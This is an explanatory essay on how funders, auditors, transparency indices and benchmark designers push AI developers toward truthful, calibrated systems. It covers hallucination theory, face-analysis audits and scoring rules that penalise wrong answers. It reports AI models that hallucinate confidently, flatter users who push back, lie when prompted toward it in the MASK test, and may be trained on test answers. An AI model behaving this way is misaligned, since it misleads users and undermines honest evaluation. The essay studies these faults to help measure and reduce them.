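# Levers for steering AI developers toward systems that help people find the truth

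## What epistemic empowerment means and who can influence AI developers

An AI system is epistemically empowering when it leaves people better able to form accurate beliefs and reason for themselves. This has become more important in practice as people have come to rely on chatbots for everyday advice, including about their health, money and legal troubles. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT had reached 1 billion weekly users by 2026. A few companies build the models behind most of these products, so when one of them changes how its model handles doubt or evidence, the change reaches a very large number of people at once. For this reason, funders, governments, courts, publishers and campaigners have all tried to influence what these companies build.

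Researchers call a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT's reply noted that the answer depends on context, then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Anthropic's Claude gave the name of an investment fund traded in New York, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the replies included an "I don't know" or a question about where the user had seen the abbreviation.

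Now suppose that another chatbot gives one reading of PGGB, states 70% confidence and links to a page that spells out the abbreviation. The user can check the page. A user who has no time to check still knows that the answer has about a 30% chance of being wrong, which may be fine for a crossword but too high for a grant application. This works only if the page supports the answer and the chatbot's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Accuracy alone helps the user less, because someone who gets a correct answer with no source and no indication of its reliability cannot tell it from a false one.

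The term also covers traits that no single fact-check would detect. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI, lists several in *Design Sketches* (2025): calibration, clarity, precision, and freedom from bias, manipulation and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe). In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden suggests testing these traits together more directly, by letting people talk with an AI about a subject and then seeing whether they answer questions on related matters better or worse than before.

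### How a developer shapes these traits

*A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains to working scientists that developers build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. During fine-tuning, the developer adjusts it to give more helpful replies, usually using human ratings.

Errors in the training text cause some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues, most of them researchers at OpenAI, proved that a flawless text would cause them too. Their argument turns a language model into a judge of truth. Take all plausible statements and divide them into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Mix valid statements from the training text half and half with random errors, and let the model sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E|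 is the number of erroneous statements. The share that it sorts wrongly then sets a floor under the share of errors in what it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to statements above the threshold and the probability that the training text assigns to them. It tends to be small because pretraining fits the model's probabilities to those of the text. The fraction |V|/|E| is also small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one true date and 364 false ones. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must also generate false ones. In a simplified setting, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives a rough minimum for the hallucination rate. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a pretrained model should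 get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capitals of countries wrong, since these appear often in the data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for Kalai's own birthday, gave three different wrong dates.

A developer can decide which subjects the training data cover well, but cleaning the data will not remove every error. Fine-tuning removes many of the remaining errors, but it can also teach a model to agree with users, because the model learns from raters who tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, recall that OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025 and blamed the update's sycophancy in part on giving too much weight to short-term signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

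Product instructions, the standing directions a developer attaches to every conversation, are quicker to change because they can alter a model's behavior without retraining. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's first inclination than one that opposed it. Prompting the chatbot to be more sycophantic widened the gap to 59 points.

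Search tools let a model fetch documents before it replies. An answer engine is a search product that uses this ability to write an answer from web sources instead of only listing links. Search helps most with rare facts that models learn poorly in pretraining, and it gives the product sources to cite. It cannot find a birthday that nobody put online, so even a model with perfect search needs a way to decline to answer.

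The developer's choice of tests affects all of these decisions, because developers use test scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms as well as to grade the finished model. A fault that the tests miss or reward can therefore survive every stage. For instance, most popular tests give a model no more credit for admitting ignorance than for guessing wrong. Developers publish part of this testing in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and risks at release (some companies call it a model card). OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026. Six days later, it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

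### Why outsiders try to steer developers

Truth competes with other goals at AI companies. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says developers optimize for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion. Tim Sanders of Harvard Business School told Axios for *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) that chatbots could show how confident the model is in each answer, but that companies have no real incentive to add this: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption."

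That is one observer's opinion, though economic theory gives it some support. Cheng and Reshidi model a company whose assistant is less reliable in some field than its advertised scores suggest, and a user who cannot tell. A source with strong evidence will often give answers the user didn't expect, so bold answers look like a sign of quality and the company gains by exaggerating. Checking can reverse this incentive because it tends to hurt the less reliable assistant, whose answers are farther from the truth. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does better by shading some answers toward what the user already thinks. Truthful reporting is not the company's best policy under any pattern of checking, even if users check every answer. The model makes the generous assumption that users know the company's reporting policy, and it does not measure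 how strong these incentives are in practice.

Finnveden argues instead from what society stands to lose. AI will come to do much of the work of finding facts, making forecasts and spreading information. Most people in power do not want a catastrophe, so if one happens, it will probably be through misjudgment, which makes better judgment very valuable. Finnveden's own estimate of the risk of AI seizing power would fall by more than half if people held well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. Timing also matters, because people who reason badly also choose bad tools for reasoning, which can make their reasoning even worse.

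Finnveden therefore concludes that epistemic abilities should advance ahead of others, so that AI becomes good at understanding and predicting the world before it becomes good at building new technologies, and better at persuading people of true claims than of arbitrary ones. Without intervention, the order may well be reversed, because engineering offers quick, clear feedback and questions of policy or strategy seldom do. A reader commenting on *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly*, another Forethought essay, thinks this has already happened, with rapid progress in coding and mathematics and very little in philosophy and long-range strategy.

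However, much well-meant work in this area will not last. Finnveden warns against projects that greater computing power will make obsolete and those that industry has good reason to pursue anyway. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, are more durable. A good one can inspire work for a long time because people keep trying to beat it, and it also shows companies and governments what the technology can do. Finnveden is less sure of this second benefit, because decision-makers may judge AI by a general impression of how clever it seems, whatever the results of a specialised forecasting test.

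By 2026, AI was doing a growing share of research and software development, and Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what this means for tools that help people reason. Two years earlier, the quality of the underlying models had limited what anyone could build. Now the main shortage is of people willing to invest in development. Forethought expects that to pass too, because anyone who can pay for enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. It will then be harder to get people to trust the right tools, and to make sure the tools are accurate where nobody can easily check. Forecasts can be checked against events, but it is hard to tell whether a conceptual argument clarifies an issue or merely satisfies the reader. A developer who trains on readers' approval may end up with a tool that only satisfies them. Forethought also worries that a mediocre early tool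 could win wide trust and keep it, partly by recommending itself.

If that is right, a large developer may soon be able to cheaply reproduce a fact-checking product that a funder pays for today. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives and small budgets focus on publicly evaluating other people's tools, which costs less than building rival ones.

### What customers may achieve unaided

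Some people expect most of this to happen without outside help. Customers dislike wrong answers, so a company whose chatbot gives fewer of them can advertise that, and its rivals have to respond. As buyers come to expect reliability, they demand more of it. *Truthful AI* (2021), which argues for explicit standards of truthfulness, grants that this cycle is somewhat plausible. Forethought's *Design Sketches* likewise allows that the problem of plain factual accuracy may be solved as models improve.

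The best evidence on this side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who gave 1,500 participants decisions drawn from 30 tasks, asked which way they were leaning, and let some of them consult a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82.3% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted it would drive them further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, it modestly improved accuracy, by 0.12 standard deviations. A comparison with 102 other models from 17 companies showed no trend toward more sycophancy over time. Participants also found a more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

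This appears to conflict with *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which found that users clearly prefer AI that validates them, but the two results can both be true. Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether people want more flattery than today's products already supply, and they suspect that existing models are close to the level users like best. If the market settles at that level, models will not become more flattering, but developers will have little incentive to make them less so.

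*Truthful AI* gives further reasons to expect the market to produce too little truthfulness. Research on truthful systems benefits every developer, so each has an incentive to let others fund it. Truthful chatbots also benefit society at large by building general trust, but customers do not pay for that benefit. Customers also cannot pay to avoid faults they do not notice. The paper draws a comparison with corruption, which varies enormously from country to country even though most customers would presumably rather deal with honest firms.

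The point about unnoticed faults seems the strongest of these. A user who acts on a wrong abbreviation will probably find out, but no obvious error will alert a user whose chatbot raised mostly supporting arguments. Arguing with the chatbot may not help either. Axios describes a Harvard study in which management consultants challenged AI answers they believed were wrong; the harder they pushed, the more the AI's replies turned to flattery and other persuasive techniques. Gross errors still occur, as PGGB shows, but customers and outsiders both press developers to fix those. Outside effort probably adds most on the faults customers are least likely to notice, which are overconfidence, one-sided evidence and citations that do not support the claim.

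### Four routes to influence

A lever is an action by an outsider that tries to change what developers build or disclose. Levers work by four routes, and many combine several, as when a foundation pays for a test and a newspaper publishes the embarrassing scores.

- Money: funders and buyers pay for work that developers would otherwise neglect, as Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, set out to do with a call for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning that closed in February 2026.
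- Measurement: researchers publish tests that make a fault visible and give developers a score to improve.
- Rules and liability: legislators and regulators impose duties on developers, and courts can make them pay for the harm that false statements cause.
- Reputation: journalists, publishers and critics expose errors in public, so that a developer who ignores them risks losing customers and standing.

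## How to tell whether a lever changed a developer's behavior

Developers often release several models a year, and each usually improves on the last in some way. A regulator who acts in March and finds fewer errors in June may be seeing an improvement that would have happened anyway. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies generally do not reveal why they change their practices, and that several causes tend to act together.

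An attributable change is a change in a developer's behavior that evidence ties to a particular lever. Looking for one takes five steps:

1. Name the behavior and measure it before the lever acts. "More truthful" is too vague. The share of citations that support the sentence they follow is specific enough for two researchers to get similar figures.
2. Check that the change came after the lever, counting from the day the developer first knew of it. That can be months before the public did.
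3. Compare developers whom the lever did not reach. If they changed just as much, something else probably moved the whole industry.
4. Look for the developer's own reason in release notes, court filings or interviews. In a 2022 study that Bommasani and colleagues describe, a researcher named Kogen interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups about a ranking of technology companies' privacy and free-expression policies, and concluded that the ranking had clear influence.
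5. Go back later to see whether the change lasted and what it cost. A chatbot that admits ignorance more often might also decline questions it used to answer correctly.

### Three grades of evidence and three depths of change

The link between a lever and a change in a developer's behavior is graded as documented if an authority ordered the developer to make the change, or if the developer named the lever as its reason. It is graded as supported if the timing and the comparison with other developers are both consistent with the lever having caused the change. Otherwise it is graded as not shown, though the lever may still have worked without anyone collecting the evidence.

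The grades measure how strong the evidence is that a lever caused a change, not how large or deep the change was. The shallowest change is in what a developer discloses, such as a new test score in a system card. A deeper change is in what the product does, for example after the developer changes its instructions or search tools. The deepest change is in how the developer trains the model, including the data and ratings it uses. A change in training can carry over into every product built on the model, while a developer can remove a product instruction as quickly as it added it.

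When a company's score on a public test goes up, outsiders often can't tell whether the model has improved or was trained on the answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 companies disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their test questions.

### Face-analysis companies named in an audit

The best worked example is a test of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Their study, *Gender Shades*, used a set of faces with far more women and darker-skinned people than most such sets, and found that the products made many more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They sent the companies the results in December 2017, in a paper that didn't name them,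 and published the results with the companies' names in February 2018.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The auditors had not given any company the test photographs between the two audits. The gap in this table is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups that a product classified worst and best.

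| Company | Named in first audit | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5 | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.4 | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates on darker-skinned women, the group with the highest error rates, fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. In August 2018, the two unnamed companies still had gaps in error rates between groups about as large as those of the named companies a year earlier, which is hard to explain if the whole industry was improving.

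IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, so their changes are documented. Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language sources and found little response from Megvii, so its change is supported rather than documented.

IBM's announcement also shows why a developer's own report is not enough evidence. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, using its own copy of the test and counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

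The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The comparison covers only five companies, and nobody assigned them at random. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos partly because it had engaged publicly with the first audit, so the publicity had reached it too. If that publicity had already led Kairos to improve, the comparison understates the audit's effect. The companies could also have tuned their products to this kind of test, since the published study contained enough detail for anyone to rebuild the test.

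IBM and Microsoft attributed the improvement largely to more diverse training data. That would be a change at the deepest level, but outsiders could confirm only what the products did.

The effect also seems to have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020), a later study of audits like this one, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. Both had released new versions after such an audit. Amazon had been one of the unnamed companies in 2018, so its result is a second piece of evidence that naming companies works. The findings also suggest that companies fix the publicly audited task without fixing related ones. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times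 more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

IBM responded to the audit by building a new collection of faces from Flickr photographs, without the consent of the people who had uploaded them. The improvement at IBM was also short-lived, because the company left the face-recognition market in June 2020.

### A transparency index with a misleading trend

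The Foundation Model Transparency Index is harder to interpret. A team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. A company gets one point for each kind of information it makes public, from a list of 100 that ranges from the sources of its training data to its rules for users. The team also meant the Index to be a lever. It hoped that seeing how they compared would motivate companies to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which announced the first edition.

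The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. This rise and fall offers little support for the conclusion that developers became more open under pressure and then less open again.

In 2023, the researchers searched for public information. In 2024, they kept the same 100 criteria but asked developers to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. This new information added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75.

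The new disclosures were real, since the team published the reports. A developer that fills in a report for the Index has more or less named the Index as its reason, so I count these disclosures as documented, at the shallowest depth. But they are weak evidence that companies had become more open in general.

Bommasani and colleagues also used Raji and Buolamwini's comparison. The eight developers previously scored in the Index averaged only one point more than the six newcomers. This is weak evidence either way, because the newcomers had also written reports for the Index, so it had influenced both groups.

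Three things then changed at once in 2025:

- Criteria: only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. Several became stricter. A developer could once earn a point for a loose description of what its model can do, and now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.
- Companies: five developers that had averaged about 63 points in 2024 dropped out. Four new ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) came in and averaged 21.5.
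- Reports: Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's own summary, puts the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report at 30%, down from 74%. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that did not, and these scored about half as much as the reports that companies wrote themselves.

Companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six items that anyone can verify publicly, such as whether a developer has released its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these items, and the others averaged 3.5. The gap is much larger on the full list, and the missing reports probably explain a good part of it.

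Averaging the published scores over fixed groups of companies gives a different picture of the trend:

| Companies compared | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year (10, 14 and 13) | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Six companies scored in all three years | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55 | 49 |
| Seven companies that wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 56 | 54 |

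The fall is 17 points overall, 6 when comparing only the same companies, and 2 when the way of reporting is also the same. That 2-point fall reflects changes in the criteria as well as changes in disclosure. It also combines large movements in opposite directions, with IBM gaining 31 points and Meta losing 29. The scores of the six long-standing companies fell more, by 11 points, because that group excludes IBM and Writer, the only two companies whose scores rose.

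Some of the decline in disclosure is real. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. These item-by-item comparisons are better evidence than the average, though there are only a few.

### Other explanations for a change

General progress is a particular problem when the behavior is factual accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 40. Its successor knows more, so it answers 80 correctly and guesses wrongly on 20. The number of false answers has halved, but the new model guesses just as readily when it does not know. Someone who had campaigned for models to admit ignorance could wrongly credit the campaign for the drop in hallucinations. Comparing only the questions each model fails to answer correctly would reveal the mistake,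 since both models guess on all of them.

Several levers also tend to act on a developer at once. Some developers told the Index's researchers that they took part because customers had asked about transparency, so customers deserve part of the credit for the 2024 disclosures. In the face-analysis case, the first audit's effect on error rates in 2018 is much easier to isolate than its effect on later sales to police. Shareholders cited the audit in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police, and several cities restricted the technology. In June 2020, after widespread protests over racial equality, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all said they would stop or pause such sales. The audit gave campaigners evidence, but these events don't show how much it contributed to the companies' decisions.

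Finally, a developer may announce work that it had already begun. IBM released its new version after only 66 days, in time for Buolamwini to present the updated results alongside the original study. It may have reacted quickly to the private warning or already had an update nearly ready. Similarly, a company could have started testing for political even-handedness before any government asked for it.

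Dated drafts, version histories and the form of a change can help show whether a lever caused it. Almost every disclosure in IBM's 2025 report, for example, follows the format of the sample answers that the Index's researchers had sent out. IBM may have decided to be more open for its own reasons, but it clearly used the Index when writing these disclosures.

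## Designing a factuality test that rewards admitting ignorance

A factuality test measures how many questions with known answers a model gets right. Most such tests count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains a model to admit ignorance often lowers its score. A test designer can reverse this by deducting points for wrong answers but not when the model declines to answer or says that it does not know.

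### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of getting someone's birthday right. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, naming a date earns 0.05 points on average and declining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average, however unsure the model is. OpenAI's researchers noted in their 2025 preprint on hallucination that this is also true when a web search finds nothing conclusive.

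Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly, and GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly. But o4-mini also got 76.8% wrong, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the questions. A penalty of about one-twelfth of a point per wrong answer would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower score had come from guessing less often rather than from having less knowledge.

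The same researchers looked at ten tests from popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while one that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than a reply with errors.

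### Setting the penalty

Some exams for people discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. The size of the deduction determines how sure a candidate should be before answering.

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. If an answer has probability q of being right, giving it earns on average

q − (1 − q)L

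points. This is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). A designer who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold t should therefore set the penalty at

L = t/(1 − t)

The average gain from answering is then (q − t)/(1 − t), which is positive when q is above t and negative when q is below it. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% need penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but by its own formula that would set the threshold at 67%.)

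Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If it guesses on the other 40, it gets 4 right and 36 wrong.

| Threshold | Penalty per wrong answer | Score if it always guesses | Score if it abstains on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 28 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −44 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −260 | 60 |

Each guess has a 10% chance of being right, so guessing raises the expected score only at thresholds below 10%. The first row of the table is plain accuracy. The second is the net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

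No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because inventing the meaning of an abbreviation usually does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and be more cautious when each one loses 9 points. They also want the popular tests to use open rubrics, because a good result on one specialist hallucination test will not make up for lower scores on many popular ones.

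Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, takes a narrower view. Its launch article for a test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that models should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as coding, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. This seems right where the user can easily check the attempt, such as by running the code. The case for a penalty is stronger where users are unlikely to notice an error. The company has since adapted at least one popular test by adding an option to decline. Its Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, with this option added.

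### How far models follow a stated penalty

An open rubric is useful only if models can recognize what they do not know and then act on it, which is harder. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models estimate their chances of being right reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero, so it would have done better by declining every question.

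The researchers then added a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this lowered all four scores by between 3 and 13 points out of 100, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. Under open rubrics, it raised all four scores at every penalty. The gain at a stated penalty of zero is less impressive, because there the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. An unstated one-point penalty also favored the safeguard, so hidden penalties can encourage caution too. Stating the penalty lets a cautious model guess when guessing is worthwhile, so it no longer has to lose on accuracy.

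Other experiments had mixed results. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions as the penalty increased, and their average scores fell far below zero. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Google's Gemma 27B did better in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). With no stated threshold, it tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%. It abstained more when the researchers set a higher threshold, though it gave its own confidence too little weight and was somewhat too cautious.

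Developers may be able to train this skill, but an earlier attempt failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the training method scores answers. The model answers the same question several times, and the method compares each reply's score with the group's average, then divides by the spread of scores. If the group contains only right and wrong answers, the division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a 9-point penalty has the same effect on training as a 1-point one.

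The researchers removed the division and scaled down the points at high thresholds so that a few huge penalties would not dominate training. This scaling doesn't change the rule for when to answer. When they raised the requested confidence from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a small model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its answers were still less accurate than the 90% requested.

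### How the hallucination rate can mislead

The test that Artificial Analysis launched in 2025 has become a prominent example of scoring that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, report accuracy, the net score (which they call the Omniscience Index) and the hallucination rate:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstentions)

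The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either got wrong or declined to answer. In the example above, the model that always guesses has an accuracy of 64%, a net score of 28 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If it abstains on the 40 questions it does not know, its accuracy falls to 60%, but its net score rises to 60 and its hallucination rate falls to 0%.

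The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than admitting ignorance, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. People often misread it as the share of all answers that are false. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50%. It gives wrong answers to 5 of the remaining 10 questions. Another model answers 40 correctly and has a rate of 20%, but it makes more errors, giving wrong answers to 12 of the remaining 60. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, took first place on net score in a reliability benchmark despite a hallucination rate of 88%, because it answered so many more questions correctly than its rivals (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*).

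The net score also has a weakness. A model that declines every question scores zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original results. None of the models came close to doing this, but a good rank can mean little when most scores are negative. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which by the formula above would lower the threshold from 50% to 33%.

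Combining the measures can create a confidence threshold for guessing that nobody chose. In its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and non-hallucination a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, one more correct answer in 100 adds 0.1 points to the index, and one wrong answer subtracts 5 points divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and otherwise abstains would lose 0.125 points for a wrong answer, so it should guess only when it is more than about 56% confident. A model that answers 90 correctly would lose 0.5 points, which raises the threshold to about 83%. The model that knows more therefore needs more confidence before a guess improves its expected score, although a false answer does a user the same harm whichever model gives it.

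A calibration score cannot replace these measures because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time, and be perfectly calibrated. A designer can avoid most of these problems by publishing the number of correct, wrong, partly correct and declined answers for each model. Anyone can then apply the penalty that fits their own use.

### Choosing what the model has to do

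Even with good scoring, a test covers only one kind of truthfulness. AA-Omniscience measures recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries, which the model must answer without documents or search tools. SimpleQA Verified, a smaller set that Google researchers made by cleaning up SimpleQA, measures recall of general knowledge in much the same way. Recall matters even for products with search, because a model has to recognize roughly what a question is about before it can look up the answer.

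The wording of the instructions also affects what a recall test measures. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes the fact that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not the size of the penalty. Without that, a model can't work out that the break-even confidence for answering is 50%, so its score partly reflects how cautious its developer made it by default. Leaving the penalty out is closer to ordinary use, since users rarely state a threshold. If the budget allows, a designer should run the questions both with and without the penalty stated.

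Other tests supply the facts and check whether the model sticks to them. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, gives models a document to summarise and counts the summaries that contain claims the document does not support. A model can do well even if it has little knowledge of its own or faithfully repeats an error in the document. It can also cheat easily by writing very little. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, which asks for longer answers based on a supplied document, deals with this by first rejecting replies that do not properly address the request. The wider FACTS suite also tests recall and the use of a search tool separately, so that a developer can see whether an error came from missing knowledge or from poor use of sources.

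A model may also know the truth and state something else. MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, asks a model what it believes in a neutral setting, then puts it in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as working as a company's publicist. It counts the second statement as a lie if it contradicts the first, so a model that is sincerely mistaken passes. Sycophancy tests apply milder pressure. The user states an opinion or disputes a correct answer, and the tester records whether the model gives in. These tests also need cases in which the user is right, or a model could get a perfect score by never changing its mind.

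Google DeepMind recently added a measure of consistency. Its Humanity's First Exam, described in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026), measures how often models get easy questions right every time. This is stricter than average accuracy, because a model that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 37% chance of answering the same question correctly 100 times in a row.

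These differences explain why the tests rank models differently. Larger models tend to recall more facts, but Jackson and colleagues found that they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Neither recalling facts nor avoiding hallucinations guarantees that a model will disagree with a user who is wrong. Rankings can differ even within one test. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different model leads on each of accuracy, net score and hallucination rate. A funder or regulator who wants to change a particular behavior should therefore choose a test that measures it directly. For example, a recall test would be of little use to a campaign against unsupported citations.

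TruthfulQA, from 2021, is now mainly of historical interest. Its 817 questions are designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as those about eating watermelon seeds. It counted "no comment" as truthful, so it also had to score whether answers were informative. Otherwise a model could do well by declining everything, a problem Jackson and colleagues later faced too. The questions and answers have been online for years, so a high score today may show only that a model was trained on them.

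### Keeping the test useful

A test stops separating good models from better ones once most of them answer most questions correctly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which dropped questions that most models already answered correctly, added new ones and rewrote some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models' scores fell as a result, although the models had not changed. Anyone tracking a developer over time therefore needs scores from the same version of the test. The same applies to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose criteria also change.

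Removing easy questions also changes what the remaining ones measure. AA-Omniscience had already tested candidate questions on leading models to make sure the set was hard. Hallucination rates on such a set show how a model behaves near the limits of its knowledge, but they don't reliably predict how often it will mislead someone asking about everyday matters.

Leaked questions are another threat. The original designers published only 10% of their questions, so that developers could practise on them without seeing the rest. Version 1.1 removed the public questions from the scored set and compared results on the public and private questions. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, the models should have scored higher on those. Across 86 models, the two scores were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991), and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower.

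This is good evidence against widespread training on the public questions, but it could miss a single model that was trained on them. A 10-point gain by one model would move the average across 86 models by only about 0.1 points, so testers should also check the gap for each model. Private questions also need protection, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the questions there and relying on the developer not to keep them for training.

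Automation makes it cheaper to replace old questions, but it can introduce bias. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the original AA-Omniscience questions from published sources, and also filtered and revised them. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this could favor models from the same family and suggest using several models in future.

Most large tests also use a language model to grade the answers. Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. This can bring back the incentive to bluff. Jackson and colleagues chose a Google model as their grader because it agreed with human graders more often than three alternatives did, but their published grading instructions are inconsistent. The instructions count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference answer is 28 million.

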